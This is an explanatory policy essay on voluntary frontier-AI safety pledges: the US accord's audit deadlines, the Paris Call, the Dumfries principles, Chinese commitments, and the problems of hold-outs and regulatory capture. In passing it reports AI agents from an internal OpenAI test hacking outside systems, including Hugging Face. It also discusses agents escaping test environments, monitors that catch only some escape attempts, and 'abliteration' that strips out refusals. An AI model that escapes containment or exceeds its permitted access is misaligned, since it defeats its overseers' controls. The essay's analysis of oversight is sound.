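The signed text contains no dates. In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December task force officials met the six companies and agreed the deadlines below.

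| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and stop them from hacking into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | How much authority the team has |
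| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if management disagrees with it |

A company could meet all of these deadlines before its auditor had tested any controls. It has to hire the auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the board committee may review compliance before there are any audit results.

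The dates still make the accord easier to check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgement that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That seems fair, because a company that hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December will clearly have broken its promise, and very little in the 2023 text could be broken so clearly. The other deadlines are softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. In the Post's account of the terms, the roadmap is the only item that a company has to announce. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so nobody can yet say whether the companies are meeting them.

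The incomplete definition of "critical areas" is a bigger gap. The signed text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the December meeting, points out that the full list is still undefined. Until someone defines it, companies can't know exactly what their minimum standards have to cover, and auditors can't tell what those standards leave out.

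The accord is also vague about how good the controls have to be. The auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment, and it catches half, it is operating as intended even though the other half succeed. An auditor could object that the target was too low, but the accord doesn't require auditors to assess the target.

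Unlike the Seoul commitments, the four layers include no condition under which a company must delay or withhold a model. Under the accord, the company must fix the problems its auditor finds, but it could release the model while still fixing them.

The parts about the internal team and the board committee respond to an apparent failure at OpenAI. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team that reports to an independent board committee can raise such warnings without going through management. Whether that would have been enough depends on what the committee is willing to do. The accord gives the committee a duty to see that problems are fixed but doesn't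 describe any powers for doing so.

Unless the president extends the task force's term, the audits could easily finish after it ends. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the deadlines. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. That report could supply the missing definitions, or a basis for a law.

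### The Frontier Model Forum as go-between

The six companies agreed to meet regularly and to update their safety standards as models improve. They communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose main public work until now has been technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous abilities.

Using the forum has practical advantages. It has worked on these subjects for three years, and a common standard would let outsiders compare one company's audit with another's, which six private standards would not. Working through the forum also saves officials from holding the same technical discussion six times.

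However, the forum's members and the accord's signatories are not all the same companies. Microsoft and Amazon belonged to the forum by May 2024 but did not sign the accord. Nvidia and xAI signed it but were not among the forum's six members at that time. If the forum's membership has not changed, Microsoft and Amazon could help to shape standards that they have not agreed to follow, and Nvidia and xAI would have to follow standards that they had less part in writing.

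The more important problem is that an industry body would write the standards for its own members. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, did much the same and did it well, but it had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant. The task force can call the companies in and embarrass them, but the accord gives it no power comparable to closing a plant.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

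Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the external audit an encouraging development but objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord leaves these decisions to each company, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do them, but the accord does lack these definitions.

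An audit could satisfy the accord and still mean little. A developer might hire the firm that helped design its controls, so the firm would be auditing its own work. Or the two might agree on a narrow scope, so that the auditor checks who can log in to the training system but not whether anyone would notice an agent escaping from it. A customer who reads that the company "passed an independent audit" would know none of this unless the report made its scope clear.

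The accord also lets a company choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", whose methods can differ greatly. Ordinary auditors examine documents, interview staff and sample records, whereas METR tested some of Anthropic's monitoring systems by attacking them. Either approach seems to meet the commitment. Experience with Responsible Care suggests that the choice matters, because certifying management systems had no detectable effect in the chemical industry.

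Desai argues that companies need both kinds of expertise and points to a new service that combines them by pairing SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeating the tests is sensible because these systems change often, and an audit of an old model is of little use in judging its replacement.

Auditors who depend on their clients for income have a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, but a large accounting firm has thousands of clients, so it can afford to lose one and has a reputation to protect with the rest. The accord creates six clients. If three firms shared the work equally, each would have two, and would risk half of its income from accord audits by upsetting one. In this respect, a concentrated market makes an agreement harder to police.

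Concentration could also make the problem easier to fix. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let the task force assign the auditors, so that no company chose or directly paid its own. That would be much simpler to arrange with six companies than with 500. Desai's proposals are more modest: minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, published methods, and an outside check on the quality of the audits. The December deadlines include none of these, and the companies were due to hire their auditors within four weeks of agreeing to the deadlines.

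### How much pressure were the companies under?

The companies faced little threat of a federal law when they signed. That same day, Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology, Rugaber and colleagues report. Robles (2026) notes in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball.

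In June, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had a bipartisan draft bill called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint as including a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals that were before Congress by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

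- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards of its own, but the regulator could still block a model it found dangerous.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to others through unintended actions.

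Any of these bills would give the government a power over dangerous models that the accord lacks, but none has passed. Even one that passed might not take effect quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028.

A weak threat of a law can still explain the signatures, because the accord costs the companies little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team, the auditor and the committee cost a company $10 million a year, and that a strict law would cost it $500 million a year. By Segerson and Miceli's inequality, the company should sign if doing so lowers the chance of the law by at least 2 percentage points. If it was already spending half of the $10 million, 1 percentage point is enough. The signatures are therefore very weak evidence of how seriously the companies took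 Congress.

Lawsuits and investors may have worried them more. OpenAI was already facing a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. Duball reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had warned potential investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company in that position benefits if it can show that an outsider checked its controls. But the audit could also hurt it, because anyone later harmed by a weakness identified in the report could use the report as evidence. This gives companies a reason besides saving money to prefer a narrow audit.

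The accord might also provide a basis for claims under consumer-protection law. A company that announces it has hired an independent auditor could face a deception claim if the auditor was not independent. The federal government doesn't seem eager to bring such claims. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which would normally bring a federal case of this kind. Even if the FTC doesn't act, state attorneys general could still sue.

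### A first step or the whole plan?

Supporters of the accord mostly defend it as a starting point. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including innovation that makes models safer. That argument is reasonable when nobody is sure which controls work, because a law that fixed today's methods of monitoring agents might be out of date before it took effect.

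The people who signed or promoted the accord disagree about what comes next. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads this as a claim that the job was done. The accord's text supports either view, since it leaves open turning the steps into law but commits nobody to doing so.

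Critics doubt that companies will police themselves against their own interests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents and warned that such failures will have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. All six companies can hire auditors and still race to release the next model first, because nothing in the accord reduces the disadvantage to a company that slows down.

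### A quick deal on easy terms

The accord shows that a small group can agree quickly. Executives from six companies signed it during one visit to the White House. The EU's code had taken most of a year to write. The signatories together run all five American companies that CNAS placed at the frontier. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one".

But the commitments in the two texts are very different, and Meta's behaviour suggests that this mattered more than the number of companies. Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025 but signed the accord 14 months later. xAI, which had accepted only one chapter of the EU code, signed the whole accord. The leading developers were much the same few companies on both occasions, but the texts differed in length, in detail and in whether a regulator could use them.

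Other explanations are possible. An American president has more influence over an American company than the European Commission does, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own in the meantime. The comparison still counts against the idea that having few developers makes demanding agreements easy to reach, because Meta turned down the demanding one.

The accord also added little for most of the signatories. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted, under the EU code's safety chapter, that outside evaluators would normally test their riskiest models. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised to. The new part for these four is probably an audit of the company's controls, rather than its models, with the results going to a board committee. Meta had made no such promise to the EU, so it may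 have to change more than the others.

Progress slowed when the discussion turned to details. The government and the companies took another nine weeks to agree on dates, and they had still not defined the critical areas. A small group has no particular advantage in agreeing on details, because six companies with different products and weaknesses can disagree about what an auditor should examine as easily as 60 can. Each of the six also knows that the accord would look much weaker without its participation.

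The small number of companies does seem to have helped with following up. The task force could bring every signatory to one meeting in December and leave with the same deadlines for all of them. Nobody did that after the 2023 commitments, which eventually had 16 signatories, but this may be as much or more because nobody in government had the job of doing it as because the group was larger.

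## What happens when companies or countries stay outside?

One capable developer outside an agreement can undo it by causing the harm the signatories were trying to prevent, or by taking their customers until they decide they can't afford to keep their promises. Every AI pledge so far has left out at least one important company or country.

### When 90% coverage is enough

Suppose ten developers each have a tenth of the world's capacity to train and run advanced models. Nine sign an agreement and the tenth refuses, so the agreement covers 90% of that capacity. Suppose also that the agreed safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from any model that has them.

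Some harms, such as AI-generated spam, grow with total use. If the ten developers' models would produce 100 units of spam a year without safeguards, and the nine signatories cut their share from 90 units to 9, the total would fall to 19, because the hold-out would still produce 10. Even if a fifth of the signatories' users moved to the hold-out, the total would be about 35, still far below 100.

A single model can cause other harms by itself. Suppose there are ten developers of equal capacity, each with a 5% chance per year of a catastrophic accident without safeguards and a 0.5% chance with them. If nine sign a commitment to use the safeguards and keep to it, the yearly chance of at least one accident falls from 40% to 9%. That reduction is well worth having, but the hold-out accounts for more than half of the remaining risk with a tenth of the capacity.

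Partial coverage helps least against someone who is looking for an unguarded model. Suppose a criminal group wants help with a biological weapon and would have a 30% chance of success with a capable model that never refuses. If all ten developers had safeguards, the chance would fall to 3%. If nine sign and add safeguards but the tenth doesn't, the group uses the tenth developer's model and its chance stays at 30%. DNA suppliers have the same problem with customers who seek out a company that doesn't screen orders.

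| Harm | Nobody signs | Nine of ten sign | All ten sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, in units per year | 100 | 19 | 10 |
| Chance of a catastrophic accident in a year | 40% | 9% | 5% |
| Chance that the attacker succeeds | 30% | 30% | 3% |

The last row applies if the hold-out's model is as capable as the others. If that model is a year behind, the attacker has to wait a year, which gives everyone else time to fix software flaws or stockpile vaccines. An agreement among the leaders can therefore be useful even if it only delays the danger.

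How the missing 10% is divided also matters. If training a frontier model takes 5% of the world's capacity, one hold-out with 10% can train one, but 20 hold-outs with 0.5% each can't unless they pool their capacity. In a concentrated market a government needs fewer signatures, but each refusal is more serious.

### How a hold-out makes restraint expensive

Suppose each signatory will accept losing up to 4% of its revenue to keep the agreement going, and each hold-out takes 3% of every signatory's revenue. The agreement survives one hold-out. A second raises the loss to 6%, and all the remaining signatories would rather leave, so a single departure can bring down an agreement that looked solid.

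Losses like these are plausible because a company that hasn't signed can serve customers with the computing power that signatories use for monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also let their safeguards depend partly on how careful their rivals are, so a single careless developer that has signed nothing can weaken their commitments.

This may be why people in the industry have asked governments to slow everyone down. Euronews' *Les concepteurs d'IA demandent aux gouvernements de ralentir le secteur* (2026) reports that AI developers made such an appeal in July 2026 after an incident. By September, major AI companies were making similar calls, according to Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026). A company has good reason to ask for this if it wants to slow down but fears losing ground, or if it wants credit for caution and expects governments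 to refuse.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch foreign ministry reproduces the full text in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026). The Call has three main commitments.

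Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This could be quite useful, since developers currently describe their tests in ways that are hard to compare.

Under the second, which concerns responsibility, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having a way to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The mention of internal use is timely because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from an internal test. Both companies signed the Paris Call.

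The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside evaluators hardly any access could plausibly keep this promise without changing anything.

The third commitment, to share information and warnings about serious incidents, also lacks details. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, whereas the EU code sets deadlines for reports. Governments make a firmer promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

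#### Who signed

The first signatories included six countries and ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society groups also signed, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

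The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, which explains the additions. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) confirms that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had joined the call. The reason for Sakana's absence is unclear.

The Dutch text and the French president's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text omits the word. The omission changes nobody's duties, but verification is what earlier pledges most obviously lacked.

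The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Of the seven developers that CNAS counted as leading or contending at the frontier, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. All seven are based in the United States or China, so the governments with the most power over them are also outside the agreement.

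One of the stricter passages commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. The United States has no binding federal standards for frontier models, so this commitment requires little of OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft in their home country. It could require more of them in Canada or Norway if those governments adopted strict standards.

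CeSIA, a French nonprofit that works on AI safety, objected that the declaration is too weak. The objection seems right, because the text sets no deadlines, no penalties and no shared limit on acceptable risk. CeSIA had already criticised voluntary principles in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints"), a newsletter on the AI summit in India, whose organisers had grouped its themes into "chakras". At that summit, CeSIA helped run a workshop on international red lines, meaning risks that no developer should be allowed to take. Adding a red line to the Paris Call would set a limit that a company could clearly violate, but it would also give companies another reason not to sign.

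### The Dumfries House Principles

Less than a month later, a second European initiative attracted some of the companies that had stayed out of the first. In September, King Charles III had invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation then developed a text in confidential talks with the participants (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). The foundation published ten principles on 4 December.

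The participants included people from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon. The last three companies had not signed the Paris Call. Ditchley also mentions "other major technology companies" without naming them.

These companies may not have agreed to anything. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse follows the BBC in calling them signatories but adds that it is unclear how far the principles bind them. The Ditchley Foundation itself refers only to participants and contributors. For OpenAI, at least, the executive George Osborne said on the record that "we welcome" the principles, but that is not a promise to follow them.

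Most of the principles are too broad to break. They include statements that AI must serve human beings and the environment, and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Developers should address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The practical notes under each principle are more specific. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes one under which people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. A journalist could check whether a hospital's AI supplier makes such appeals possible, but no organisation is responsible for checking, and a company that ignores the principles faces no penalty.

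Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. The wider list of companies does little to address his objection. The Dumfries text probably attracted Google and Amazon partly because it required so little of them, although an invitation from the King must have helped.

### What overlapping pledges add

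The table shows how the main pledges overlap. For Dumfries it shows only whether Ditchley named the company as a participant.

| Company | Seoul (2024) | EU code (2025) | US accord (2026) | Paris Call (2026) | Dumfries (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Took part |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Took part |
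| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Took part |
| Nvidia | Not among the original 16 | No | Yes | No | Took part |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Not named |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | Not named |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column of the table. Every American frontier developer has accepted at least one commitment, which is somewhat reassuring. Even Meta, which had refused the EU code, accepted the US accord.

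Adding up the signatories of different agreements makes coverage look better than it is. Suppose one company promises outside audits in Washington and another promises incident alerts in Paris. Both have signed an agreement, but neither safeguard covers both companies. If a Google model escaped from a test, the Paris Call would not oblige Google to warn the signatories, whatever else Google had signed.

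A new pledge is worth having if it adds a company, a duty or a check. The Paris Call added the promise about shutting models down and brought in some smaller companies. Dumfries brought in several companies but added no clear duty. Neither added a check. When several pledges are available, a company can also point to the one with the easiest terms when critics ask what it is doing about safety.

Governments also stay out of each other's initiatives. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September 2026 leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign. Seven weeks later, France had its own declaration.

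Britain hopes to bring the absent countries in through the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants world leaders to approve an AI agreement at the Manchester summit that November. He has also warned that waiting until then would be too slow.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Alibaba and DeepSeek have signed safety commitments that the AI Industry Alliance of China organised in December 2024, as have 15 other Chinese companies, including Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The alliance has close ties to the state, because a research institute under China's industry ministry runs its secretariat.

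The Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, pointed out in January 2025 that much of this resembles what Western companies had promised. But the Chinese companies did not make the most demanding promises in the Seoul text, which were to publish thresholds for severe risks and to stop if they could not keep a model below them.

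Outsiders know very little about whether the companies have complied. No public study has scored all 17 the way Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories. One discouraging sign is that Zhipu, which signed in both Seoul and China, still had no published safety framework in December 2025, though it may have done more testing than it disclosed.

Commitments may be less voluntary in China, where companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many public chatbots since 2023. The government can use this power to press a company to keep a promise that isn't written into law. But the rules have focused on chatbots' answers to the public, and it is unclear how much officials ask about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or escape from a test environment.

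The Chinese commitments cover companies that American and European governments are unlikely to recruit. But they do not give Chinese and American developers a common standard or any way to check on each other. A developer in California that wants to know whether DeepSeek tested its latest model still has to rely on what DeepSeek publishes.

### Will the market stay concentrated?

The top group of companies has been fairly stable. Early in 2026, forecasters cited by CeSIA gave a Chinese model only a 12% chance of entering the world's top three by the end of the year. In early December, the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

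Rising costs help keep the group small. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. AI data centres are growing too. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest one operating, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Meanwhile, matching an older model gets cheaper. Another Epoch AI study from 2024 found that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by nearly two-thirds each year. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today and both trends held for two years, the newest model would then cost about $5.8 billion, which very few companies could afford. Matching today's model would cost a little over $100 million, within the budget of many companies.

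Running a model of a given quality is getting cheaper even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one unusually fast case, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

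A few companies can stay at the frontier while more developers become able to build models that pose a particular danger. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the number of developers that can reach that level keeps growing. An agreement among today's leaders will cover most of those developers at first, then a shrinking share. Its members would have to keep recruiting companies that were too small to matter when the agreement was signed.

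### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, shorten that period further, because a newcomer does not have to train anything. The strongest are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI put the average lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025, but it used different measures, so the gap may not have shrunk that much.

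Most promises about safe use depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close a customer's account, correct a safeguard that fails or switch the model off. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this. The user can also remove the model's safeguards. The Paris Call mentions one technique, "abliteration", which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests.

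The signatories only "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open development. One benefit is that outside researchers can study an open model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow. But the promise to shut down models within a developer's control doesn't cover downloaded copies, so if Mistral AI stopped its own servers, other people's copies of its open models could keep running.

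A useful promise about an open-weight model has to take effect before release. A developer can test what the model does after someone strips out its safeguards, remove dangerous material from the training data, or keep the weights private if the results are bad. If it releases a dangerous model, it can't withdraw it, and a later agreement won't help.

### Chips and cloud services

A few chip and cloud companies dominate the supply of computing power. This supply is likely to stay concentrated for longer than the supply of models, because a rival can copy an AI training method far more quickly than a chip factory. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, though China is trying to build its own alternatives.

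Chip and cloud companies could constrain developers that would never sign a safety pledge. If the big cloud companies agreed to identify every customer that rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, a developer that wanted to avoid identification would have to build its own data centre or find another supplier. An agreement covering 90% of rented computing power could do a lot of good, provided the remaining 10% was too scattered for a large training run.

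The recent pledges make little use of suppliers' control over chips and computing power. Nvidia signed the US accord and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but neither text includes a promise to check who is buying chips or renting computing power. Chip companies also have a reason to resist such checks, since every customer they turn away is a lost sale. Governments have mostly relied instead on export controls, which are legally binding.

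Control over computing power works best for limiting training and large-scale use. It does much less to limit the use of a model that is already public, because users can run many open-weight models on a single server, and some on a laptop. As costs fall, they will be able to run more capable models this way each year.

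## What are the costs of bargaining with a few dominant firms?

A government that needs only a handful of signatures can't easily do without any of them, and the companies know it. They can use this leverage to ask for weaker terms, a large role in drafting the rules, or permission to coordinate with their rivals. They can also support standards that newcomers would struggle to meet.

### Weak terms

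Suppose a government wants five developers to adopt the same safety measures. Officials would settle for measures costing each company $5 million a year, because they want a deal to announce at a summit. The companies fear a law and would each accept up to $30 million. The threat of a law sets only the upper limit, and bargaining power decides where the deal falls. If g is the government's share of that power, from 0 to 1, the measures will cost each company, in millions of dollars,

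5 + 25g

The figure is $17.5 million if bargaining power is equal and $10 million if the government has a fifth of it. Both agreements would have the same five signatories and coverage.

A small group of large companies has other advantages in this bargaining. Officials can't see a company's costs, so a company that would accept a cost of $30 million can claim that $10 million is its limit. Large companies can also afford to lobby. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, puts the combined spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft on influencing EU technology rules at more than €35 million in 2025.

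Olson's argument about small groups applies to lobbying as well as to safety. One of five large firms may gain enough from weaker rules to pay for a campaign alone, whereas each of 50 smaller firms would rather let another firm pay. A campaign that halves the chance of a law also halves the most that the companies will accept in a bargain.

But a larger group may produce no agreement. Suppose each company has its own limit on the costs it will accept, equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $60 million, and all of them must sign. With five companies, the chance that all would accept measures costing them $5 million each is about 65%. With 50 companies, it is about 1%. Officials could leave out the most reluctant of the 50, but that is a poor solution when one careless developer can create the risk. Having few firms therefore makes a deal more likely, but does not ensure that its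 terms are good.

A government is best protected against weak terms when it can do without the deal. If officials had the votes to pass a law, they might refuse anything below $24 million, and even the weakest agreement they would accept would be fairly demanding. This is one reason the EU, which had already passed a law, could ask more of the leading developers than the White House did.

### Who writes the rules

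Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The danger is greater when the industry employs most of the people who understand the technology. The best-documented case in AI is the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation into the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice, based on interviews with insiders and on companies' lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). CADE Project's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the investigation described as having privileged access. The European Writers' Council, which took part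 in the process, made a similar complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital-rights group, objected that the draft now listed discrimination and harm to privacy as optional risks. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament then urged the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to reject "if necessary" any code that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy. These objections had little effect. The final code tells developers to look for threats to fundamental rights, but leaves them out of the four risks that every developer must always consider.

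The Commission's defence is that independent experts ran the process and about a thousand stakeholders could take part. The companies argued that the drafts required more than the AI Act did, which would mean their lobbyists were defending the law as legislators had passed it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU.

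There is good evidence that access was unequal. All thousand participants could send comments, but developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, and most others did not. The evidence that this access changed the text is weaker. CDT itself traced the change on fundamental rights to a narrow reading of the act, under which a systemic risk has to result from a model's most advanced capabilities. The experts could have adopted that reading without any lobbying. Meta also refused to sign the finished code, so it didn't get everything it wanted. Some of the pressure came from the US government, whose mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

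In June 2025 campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, alleging that consultancies helping the Commission draft the EU's AI code had conflicts of interest (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a concentrated industry, because many of the people who know how frontier models work have worked for one of a few developers or hope to sell to them.

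Industry may have more influence over the formal standards that will eventually replace the code. These matter more legally, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that only 9% of the members of JTC21, the European committee responsible for AI standards, came from civil society. An executive from Huawei's research arm chaired the equivalent international committee. Standards need engineers, most of whom work for companies, and attending years of technical meetings is expensive, so a government that wants other groups to take part will probably have to pay for them.

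### When cooperation breaks competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output.

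Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, applied EU competition law to 14 kinds of cooperation between AI developers, from sharing windfall profits to helping a rival in order to make a race less intense. They concluded that several could infringe Article 101. For safety agreements, the legal risk depends mainly on whether the companies remain free to decide what they release and when.

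| What the rivals do | Section 1 (US) | Article 101 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety information, such as a new way to defeat safeguards | Rule of reason; low risk if they keep to safety | Usually lawful if they reveal nothing about prices or product plans |
| Adopt a common test | Rule of reason; usually lawful if each company decides what to do with the result | Usually lawful if the process is open and using the test is voluntary |
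| Jointly delay a product | Possibly illegal per se, as a limit on output | Probably a restriction by object, so it would have to meet all four conditions |

If Anthropic warns Google about a prompt that makes models explain how to produce a nerve agent, both companies' users are safer and neither company has promised to sell less. A shared test for whether a model can escape from its test environment also leaves each company free to compete. But if the companies agree that nobody may release a model that fails the test, they have jointly agreed to delay releases depending on the result.

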